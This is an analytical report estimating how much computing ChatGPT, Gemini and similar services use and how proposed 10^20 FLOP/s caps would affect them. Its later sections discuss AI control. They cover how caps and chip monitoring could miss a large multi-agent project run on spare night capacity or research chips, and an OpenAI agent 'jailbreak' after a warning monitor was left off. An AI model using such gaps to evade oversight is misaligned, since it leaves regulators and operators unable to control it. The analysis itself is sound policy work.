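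| Google DeepMind's chips, May 2026: capacity | 2.5 x 10^21 | Above | Above | Above | Above | – |
| Service with 1 trillion tokens a year: work | 6 x 10^15 | Below | Below | Below | Below | – |
| Service with 1 trillion tokens a year: capacity | About 10^17 | Undetermined | Below | Below | Below | Utilisation; size of the rented hardware |

### How much error the results can absorb

Results for work depend on model size, while results for capacity depend on number format. Better measurements of chips therefore can't settle whether Google's work exceeded 10^20 FLOP/s. Utilisation matters when an estimate infers work from capacity, as for Colossus 2, or the number of chips from work, as for Neon.

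Some results would hold even if the estimates were far off. If a model with 900 billion active parameters wrote 600 tokens a second, one conversation would take 1.1 x 10^15 FLOP/s, still 90 times below the lowest limit. Even if ChatGPT's model had only 30 billion active parameters, the service's total computing would fall below 10^17 FLOP/s only if the average message involved just 33 new tokens. With a model of that size, Google's total in May would have been below 10^19 FLOP/s only if a cache had supplied more than 86% of its tokens. OpenAI's fleet would comply with Aguirre's cap only if Epoch AI had overestimated the fleet by a factor of 17.

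Much smaller errors could reverse the results for ChatGPT and Google at the 10^20 cap. ChatGPT's middle estimate is about a fifth of the cap, and larger models and longer reasoning together could raise it to the cap. Google's estimate for the reference model is 2.4 times the cap, so it would fall just below if the average model were 60% smaller.

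## How long will these results hold, and what would a limit leave each user?

If the computing behind ChatGPT's messages grows as fast as the industry's traffic or hardware, it will reach Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in about 9 to 17 months. Smaller models could delay that considerably. Under a cap on all the work a company does for users, each of 1.2 billion weekly users could have about 36,000 tokens a day from the reference model, over five times what the average user's chats use. Under a cap on installed capacity, each user's share would be a tenth of that or less. Heavy use of coding agents takes far more than an equal share under either cap.

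### How fast AI use is growing

Google has the longest public series of token counts. At Google's 2026 developer conference, Pichai gave the totals for May of each year, and he gave the other two totals on an earnings call (Pichai, 2025). The second-to-last column shows the computing rate with the reference model, and the last column shows the average model size at which Google would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Both columns assume that no tokens came from a cache.

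| Month | Tokens per month | FLOP/s with the reference model | Active parameters needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 7 x 10^17 | 14 trillion |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 3.7 x 10^19 | 270 billion |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 7.5 x 10^19 | 130 billion |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 9.9 x 10^19 | 100 billion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.4 x 10^20 | 41 billion |

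If Google's average model had been the size of the reference model throughout, the company would have passed 10^18 FLOP/s in about June 2024, 10^19 around January 2025 and 10^20 in October 2025.

Growth has slowed, from 49-fold in the first year to almost sevenfold in the second. Over the last seven months of the series, the total grew 2.5-fold, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. Google's API grew at a similar pace. According to Rijo, it went from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in the year to October 2026, a 4.6-fold increase.

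Epoch AI puts the growth in demand for tokens higher, at around 10 times a year, based on Google's totals and on Exponential View's estimate for all providers. It expects the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4 times a year. A quantity that multiplies by g every year takes 1 / log10(g) years to rise tenfold, so a tenfold rise takes:

- 12 months at 10 times a year
- 18 months at 4.6 times a year
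- 23 months at 3.4 times a year

Companies can't serve more tokens than their chips can process. If tokens grow tenfold in a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, each token has to use about a third as much capacity, through smaller models or busier chips. Over several years, 3.4-fold annual growth is therefore a better guide than tenfold to how fast operations per second will increase. Google already seems to be at this limit, since Pichai described the company in July 2026 as still "supply constrained".

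### Smaller models of equal quality

A new model can often match an older one with far fewer parameters, and so with fewer operations per token. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) divides the size that a standard series of models would need to reach an open model's benchmark scores by that model's actual size. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, a model needs only about an eleventh as many parameters after a year, which would offset a tenfold rise in tokens.

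That is probably too optimistic for a chatbot, because benchmark scores cover only part of what people use chatbots for. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining price drop was threefold each year, which they interpret as the effect of better algorithms.

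If the number of operations per token fell to a third each year, a tenfold rise in tokens would raise total operations by a factor of 3.3, almost exactly the growth in capacity. But some of the threefold saving may come from using fewer tokens per task, which the token counts would already reflect.

Google's costs fell even faster. In the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported that the company cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, a factor of 4.5. He credited both optimised models and better utilisation, but better utilisation lowers costs without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in operations was probably smaller.

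There may also be a limit to how far models can shrink. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gave 100 open-weight models the same obscure-fact test that underlies one of the size estimates for GPT-5.5. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. Li argues that a model can learn to reason more efficiently but has to store facts it can't work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum.

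This limits operations less than it seems to. Li also found that knowledge depends more on a model's total parameters than on its active ones, so a mixture-of-experts model can store many facts and still perform few operations per token.

Companies can also spend the savings on better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A service's total computing could rise or fall, depending on how many of its users get those models.

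### When services would reach 10^20

The table starts from the middle estimates for late 2026 and applies each growth rate directly to operations per second. The first two rates come from token counts, so they are too high if models shrink.

| Service | FLOP/s now | At 10 times a year | At 4.6 times a year | At 3.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 6.8 x 10^19 | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
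| ChatGPT messages | 1.8 x 10^19 | 9 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| Gemini 4 Neon, API | 1.4 x 10^19 | 10 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| Gemini app, text | 1.1 x 10^19 | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |

The starting points are much less certain than the growth rates. A fivefold error in the estimate for ChatGPT would move the date it reaches the cap by 8 to 16 months. OpenAI's combined traffic may already have passed the cap.

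More users alone won't take ChatGPT to 10^20 FLOP/s soon, because at today's usage per person it would need over 6 billion users. Each person would have to send more messages, or each message would have to take more computing. Both are plausible. By Pichai's figures, daily requests to the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026 while its users slightly more than doubled, so the average user made about three times as many requests.

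A single conversation, at 10^13 FLOP/s, is much further below the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. If its rate of computing rose as fast as the price of running the leading models, by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, it would reach the limit in roughly 6 to 15 years.

### Each user's share of a company-wide cap

Suppose a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s covers everything a company does for users, and the company divides it equally among 1.2 billion weekly users:

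10^20 FLOP/s / 1.2 x 10^9 users = 8.3 x 10^10 FLOP/s per user

This comes to 7.2 x 10^15 FLOP a day, enough to process 36,000 tokens with the reference model. The same amount would process 120,000 tokens with a model that has 30 billion active parameters, or 12,000 with one that has 300 billion.

If the cap applies to the chips' peak speed and they average a tenth of it, each user's share falls to 3,600 tokens a day. If they average 5%, which is probably closer to the truth for chips that serve users, the share is 1,800. A cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would allow each user 3,600 tokens a day if it applied to the computing actually done, or 360 if it applied to peak speed and the chips averaged a tenth of it.

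The next table shows how many days' worth of each allowance various uses would take. The Meta rows use the average of 23.5 million tokens per employee per day and assume 25 input tokens for each output token.

| Use | Tokens processed | 36,000 a day | 3,600 a day | 360 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coding-agent request, 90% of input cached | 3,500 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| One answer with long reasoning | 5,500 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
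| An average ChatGPT user's day | 6,700 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 19 |
| One coding-agent request, nothing cached | 26,000 | 0.7 | 7 | 72 |
| A Meta employee's day, 90% of input cached | 3.2 million | 88 | 880 | 8,800 |
| A Meta employee's day, nothing cached | 23.5 million | 650 | 6,500 | 65,000 |

Ordinary chat would fit easily within a limit of 36,000 tokens a day per user, even with several long-reasoning answers. At 3,600 tokens, the average user would have to cut back by almost half. At 360, each user could send about one message every five days.

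Published comparisons of token use by agents and chats differ enormously. The programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 figures, in which agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. Multiplying ChatGPT's average message by these figures gives 7,200 and 27,000 tokens, both within the largest allowance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat. Those agents had to fix problems in whole software projects, so their tasks were probably much longer than those in Anthropic's average. Of the 500 problems, the one that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. That difference is more than six months of the largest allowance, before any reduction from caching.

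A company could divide its computing unequally. At the cap, the reference model could process 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.8 million people who use AI as much as Meta's employees do, or 14 million with 90% of the input cached. Epoch AI cites figures of about 30 million software engineers worldwide and 47% of developers using AI daily in 2025, which imply about 14 million engineers who use AI daily. With that caching, one company could serve all of them at Meta's level of use, but it would have no computing left for ChatGPT's other users.

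Two other factors reduce the computing available for chat. OpenAI's API would take half of a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s if its traffic stayed the same and went through the reference model. A speed limit also applies at every moment, so a company can't save unused nighttime capacity for the next afternoon. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, average use can't exceed half the cap. A monthly budget of operations, like the one Barnett describes, would avoid this problem.

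### Ways to serve users within a cap

A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on work would not require OpenAI to reduce the computing it uses for ChatGPT's messages. A limit of 10^19 on work would require OpenAI to cut that computing by almost half. A limit of 10^20 on capacity, with chips running at 5% of their peak, would require a cut of nearly three quarters.

Switching to smaller models saves the most computing. Going from 100 billion active parameters to 30 billion cuts operations by 70%, and going to 16 billion cuts them by 84%. Google made this kind of change when it restricted free Gemini users to Flash-Lite. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models if computing runs short, but it expects those models to catch up quickly with today's best. Users would then mainly notice a delay in getting new capabilities.

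Shorter reasoning saves much more computing on some answers than on others. A long-reasoning answer would take an eleventh of the operations without its 5,000 hidden tokens. If reasoning makes up 600 of the average message's 1,000 output tokens, as Epoch AI's small test suggests, removing it would save a third of the operations. In *Tokenomics* (2026), a study of agents that develop software, reasoning made up 21.6% of the tokens and input 53.9%, so caching the input would probably save more for those agents than shortening the reasoning. Shorter reasoning would also make answers to hard questions worse.

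Caching has probably delivered most of its savings for chat already. Raising the cached share of an 8,000-token prompt from 90% to 95% would cut the operations for the whole request by about 22%. For a coding agent that reuses nothing, raising the cached share to 90% would cut operations by 87%. How much caching helps depends on what the limit measures. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching reduces the computing needed for repeated text but leaves the number of tokens the same. Aguirre suggests that chips could require a licence for a set amount of "time, or FLOPs, or possibly tokens". If the licence were set in tokens, caching might not help at all.

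The effect of usage limits is the hardest to estimate, because companies don't publish how much their heaviest users consume. In the earlier example, 35 million users of OpenAI's agents needed about as much computing as all of ChatGPT's messages. Halving those users' allowance would cut the combined total by about a quarter without affecting anyone who only chats.

If the cap applies to capacity, a company can also keep its chips busier. Raising average use from 5% to 10% of peak doubles the number of answers the same chips can give. Speculative decoding also helps under a capacity cap, but it slightly increases the amount of computing that would count toward a limit on computing done.

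Some work could move to users' own devices, where a company-wide cap would presumably not count it. Epoch AI's review *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a consumer graphics card reach the frontier's level within a year. A top-end card of the kind Aguirre considered, at 3.3 x 10^14 FLOP/s, is about 4,000 times as fast as one user's share of the cap. Most people don't own such a card, though, and phones are far slower.

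A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on capacity would be very hard to meet. Running at 5% of peak, hardware at that limit would provide 5 x 10^17 FLOP/s for answers. Even with 16 billion active parameters and a third fewer tokens, answering ChatGPT's messages would take almost four times that.

### If governments tighten the caps

Aguirre calls 10^20 FLOP/s a starting value, "adjustable as appropriate". He expects better algorithms may require a lower limit, and cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, he writes, a limit on computing would not stay useful for very long.

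A cap lowered at that pace from 10^20 FLOP/s would fall below ChatGPT's present rate in just under two years and reach 10^19 FLOP/s in two and a half. Progress may be much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computing needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with the usual estimate of about 3. A regulator keeping pace with those rates would lower the cap tenfold every 7 to 10 months. The estimate is for training, and the computing needed to run models may not fall as quickly.

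Tightening a company-wide cap wouldn't necessarily take away the service people have now. If the cap and the operations per answer both fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, a company could keep giving the same number of answers of the same quality, but it could not use the efficiency gains for better models, longer reasoning or more users. Consumers would lose more if the regulator tightened the cap at the pace of the fastest-improving capabilities, because the computing needed for ordinary answers might fall more slowly.

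If the cap applied to each conversation separately, lowering it would take much longer to affect consumers. A conversation that uses 10^13 FLOP/s would stay within the cap for over 17 years if the regulator divided the cap by 2.5 each year, and for almost 4 years if it divided the cap by 60 each year.

Aguirre also expects the caps to apply to smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, perhaps eventually to single chips. He notes that the cost of a given computing performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At his 2025 price of about $5 million for 10^18 FLOP/s, hardware for 10^20 FLOP/s cost around $500 million. If the trend continues, it will cost $50 million in 2031.

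An answer takes the same number of operations on any chip, so cheaper chips don't change how many people a company can serve within a cap. But they let smaller companies buy enough hardware to exceed the cap. If the cap is on capacity, a company with a modest consumer service could break it with equipment it hardly uses.

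## Does a service's total computing say anything about the danger the limits address?

A chatbot service's total computing is a poor guide to how dangerous the service is now, because it adds up millions of small, unrelated jobs. It is a better guide to what the company could do if it used the same chips for one project. Operators can switch chips between jobs within minutes, and 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run about 10 million agents at once. Nobody has shown what that many agents could achieve together. Anthropic's search for new enzymes, which used 949 agent sessions, averaged less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^20 FLOP/s.

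### Too fast or too many

Aguirre wants the caps to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from working too quickly for people to control. He compares controlling such fast AI to running a company where everyone else works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive. He also warns that superintelligent systems could form groups much larger and more effective than human ones.

A single agent needs very little computing to outpace a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second. An agent a hundred times as fast would write about 840 tokens a second, which takes 1.7 x 10^14 FLOP/s with the reference model. But agents may need more tokens than people for the same work. In software tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI models, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour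 of human work. At 1 million tokens, working a hundred times as fast as a person would take 5.6 x 10^15 FLOP/s, which is still only 1/18,000 of Aguirre's cap.

The cap therefore does little to restrain a single fast agent, but it could limit how many agents work together or how much computing they use for each decision.

### The case for ignoring the total

ChatGPT's conversations share no goal, and one user's conversation doesn't feed into another's. A person also sets the pace of an ordinary chat, because the model stops after each answer until the user replies.

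At 10^20 FLOP/s, the reference model generates 500 million tokens a second. Reading all of them would take about 60 million people, each reading 8 tokens a second nonstop. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each reads only the answers to their own questions. Users aren't safety inspectors, but in an ordinary chat a person sees the answer before it has any effect. In a project of 10 million agents, nobody would be reading the output this way before the agents acted on it.

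The total also rises with a service's popularity, even if the model stays the same. A cap on totals could force the company behind a popular chatbot to turn users away while a company with fewer users ran a more capable system. It could also miss a dangerous project, since the enzyme search used only about 1/30,000 as much computing per second as ChatGPT's messages.

All the conversations use the same model, so a fault in its weights is present in every copy and could do harm on a large scale even if the copies never communicate. But the number of users would be a better measure of that risk than FLOP/s, because a small model can have the same fault as a large one.

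### What 10 million agents amount to

The figure of 10 million is for agents that each write 50 tokens a second with the reference model and read nothing. A coding agent that reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, with 90% of the tokens it reads cached, processes 3.5 new tokens per token written, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the computing actually done would allow about 2.9 million such agents.

How many people could do the same work is much less certain. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 is equivalent to an hour of expert labour, for tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI compares other methods, including one based on the brain's computing speed. Applied to 10^20 FLOP/s, these methods give very different answers:

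| Basis of the comparison | Human equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| A brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s | 100,000 brains working nonstop |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 5 to 54 million people working eight-hour days |
| Milkweed's figure, with chips at 5 to 10% of their peak | 6 to 12 million people working eight-hour days |
| Human thinking at 380 words a minute | 180 million people working eight-hour days |

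Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. One of its two methods assumed that OpenAI could perform 10^25 FLOP a day for users, or 1.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly above Aguirre's cap. The other started from message counts and gave 20 trillion tokens a day, which would take 4.6 x 10^19 FLOP/s with the reference model.

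These workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have a combined staff of around 10,000. If a company assigned 1% of 10 million agents to AI research, it would have 100,000 agents on that work, ten times the combined staff. Aguirre mainly fears that AI will improve itself in a runaway process, so using the chips for AI research would worry him far more than using them for chat.

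### Spare capacity at night

A company could run some of these agents when demand is low, without taking computing away from its users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles in demand throughout a year of production data. The size of the swing varies between services. *MOLT* (2026) reports that peak load over a week was 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1 times the average in three sets of records. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 1.7 times the average in a single day of Microsoft's traffic.

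Suppose that demand rises and falls in a smooth wave that peaks at 1.7 times the average, and that the company has just enough chips for the peak. At the quietest time, demand is 0.3 times the average, which leaves spare computing equal to 1.4 times the average.

| Service | Average FLOP/s | Spare FLOP/s at the quietest time | Agents, writing only | Coding agents, with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
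| ChatGPT messages | 1.8 x 10^19 | 2.5 x 10^19 | 2.5 million | 0.7 million |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | 6.8 x 10^19 | 9.5 x 10^19 | 9.5 million | 2.7 million |

The true numbers may be lower, because a service with users in every time zone probably has a smaller gap between peak and average use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 278 servers at the peak of one day in February 2025 and 226.75 on average, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). If ChatGPT had the same peak-to-average ratio of 1.23, its spare capacity would run about 800,000 agents, counting only writing.

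### How quickly operators reassign chips

DeepSeek already does this, using all its servers for users when demand is high and moving some of them to research and training at night. On the day in question, an average of about 410 chips were free for other work.

Switching a chip to other work can take seconds. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that keeps an idle model's weights in ordinary memory. It frees the model's AI chips in about a second and restores the model in about four, while starting it from scratch takes more than four minutes. Using a week of records from 1,100 chips, they estimate that services could lend out up to 38% of their chip time. A busy chatbot would have less to lend, since these chips ran rarely used models.

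Gao and colleagues' system avoids switching by keeping two models on the same chips, one for users and one for agents that practise tasks as part of their training. Users get priority. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and users' answers still met their time targets.

The largest of these examples, DeepSeek's, involved only about 2,200 chips. Switching hundreds of thousands could take longer, but an operator can switch many at once because separate copies of a model don't depend on each other. Even if the switch took a day, the quarterly reports in the first phase of Aguirre's plan could miss it.

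Companies also reassign computing for longer periods. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story, reports that OpenAI scaled back projects including its video generator Sora and moved computing and staff to its coding agent, Codex. A company can also rent its spare capacity to another. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI startups that may have rented more servers than they could use.

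However, a company could start a large project without taking computing away from its chatbot. Research and training used at least half of OpenAI's fleet of chips at the end of 2025. At 5 to 10% of its peak speed, that half could run 4 to 8.5 million agents, counting only the computing they need for writing. A cap on serving alone would not cover the chips that the company would probably use first.

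A cap on all the company's computing would cover them, but it might not reduce the largest possible project by much. With the 5 to 7 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026, OpenAI could run about 25 to 70 million agents at the same utilisation. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the computing actually done would cut that to 10 million, and the same cap on the chips' peak speed would cut it to between 500,000 and 1 million.

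### What groups of agents have achieved

The public evidence from 2026 comes from much smaller groups of agents. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI demonstrated 16 agents solving research-level mathematics problems together. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, running them all on the reference model would take 1.6 x 10^14 FLOP/s, about 1/600,000 of the cap. Anthropic's enzyme search averaged about four times that speed.

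Neither example shows how far one agent would have got with the same computing. The enzyme search was easy to divide because agents could look through different parts of a large database. A single agent would have needed much longer to search the same data. A mathematical proof can be harder to divide, since later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Results from 16 or 949 agents are not a reliable guide to how 10 million would perform. A group that large might waste most of its effort on coordination and repeated work, or it might make discoveries that no small group could. But the results suggest that a group can do useful research with a tiny fraction of the computing the cap allows. If groups of a few thousand agents turned out to be dangerous, a cap of 10^20 would be far too high to stop them.

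### More computing for each task

A company could instead use the same chips to run fewer agents and let each reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites evidence that multiplying the computing used to run a model by 10 can improve it as much as multiplying its training computing by 3 to 10. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP when it gets 10,000 times as much computing per task. Under the 3-to-10 range, the equivalent training computing would be between 8 x 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP.

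As each agent uses more computing, the number that can run at once falls in proportion. If each agent used 10,000 times as much computing as the reference agent, 10^20 FLOP/s would run 1,000 of them instead of 10 million. A company-wide cap on computing work would limit both the number of agents and the work each one does, since it covers the product of the two, while a cap on each conversation would limit only the work per agent.

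Even that limit would be loose at 10^20 FLOP/s, because one conversation could use 10 million times as much computing as an ordinary chat. Ord notes that the gains from extra computing often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so most of the known benefit would be available well within the cap. Companies are trying to extend the gains beyond that point. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

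Extra reasoning helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It is also hard to detect from a service's total computing. A single agent using 10,000 times the usual computing would run at 10^17 FLOP/s, about half a percent of the computing used for ChatGPT's messages. A developer could also use such agents internally to train its next model, and the service's total would not include that work.

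### Monitoring chips or monitoring purposes

The most practical argument for counting the total is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are used for. Software is easy to copy, change and move across borders, whereas AI chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Aguirre argues that inspectors could rely on usage data from the hardware, without access to anyone's conversations or models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the specialised supply chain as a source of leverage, but expresses doubt about whether restraint is feasible internationally.

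Companies don't always watch what their agents are doing. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI had a tool to detect warning signs in a model's reasoning but hadn't turned it on, because the company had underestimated the model. After what the article calls an agent "jailbreak", OpenAI paused training of stronger models.

Consumer products also make it harder for outsiders to judge what the computing is used for. OpenAI has built Codex's agent abilities into ChatGPT Work, so the same product can answer a quick question or work through a long task without waiting for a person. But millions of agents working for different customers aren't a single project.

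Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes giving each group of machines only enough memory and network capacity to serve models up to a fixed size. This could make it much harder to switch a data centre from serving models to training them. It would do less to restrict groups of agents, because all the text a rack produces takes only about 13 megabits a second, and the rack needs that connection to answer ordinary users anyway.

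Few critics have addressed caps on running speed, but objections to other limits on computing apply here too. Leahy and Alfour argue that as algorithms improve, existing data centres will be able to run more powerful models, perhaps even superintelligence. *Beyond the Threshold* objects that any fixed threshold becomes outdated as efficiency improves. Aguirre answers that the caps can be adjusted, and that even imperfect limits would gain time.

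*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* comes closest to defending the use of totals. It argues that the number of operations per second is a better measure of AI's collective thinking speed than a chip's clock speed. It estimates the combined computing speed of all human brains at 8 x 10^24 FLOP/s, which is 80,000 times Aguirre's cap and about 400 times the 16-bit peak of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That comparison supports tracking the world's total more than it supports capping one company's.

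### Facts and precaution

Some of the disagreement is factual. A company can quickly switch chips from chat to another job, which supports counting a service's total computing. The evidence on present danger supports the opposing view, because running many separate chats doesn't make any one of them more capable. It is still unknown how much one more agent adds to a group of a million, how far longer reasoning can substitute for training, and whether inspectors could tell a disguised project from ordinary traffic.

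Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. A cap on total computing would be meant to rule out a project that nobody is known to have attempted, but it could restrict a service that 1.2 billion people use. Aguirre favours precaution because governments would find it hard to withdraw a dangerous system once people were using it. Scher and colleagues also want conservative limits.

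A strongly precautionary proposal can still leave chatbots uncapped. Scher and colleagues would not restrict existing services, partly because controls on inference would need "more invasive measures". They would accept such controls if a model could automate a substantial part of AI development.
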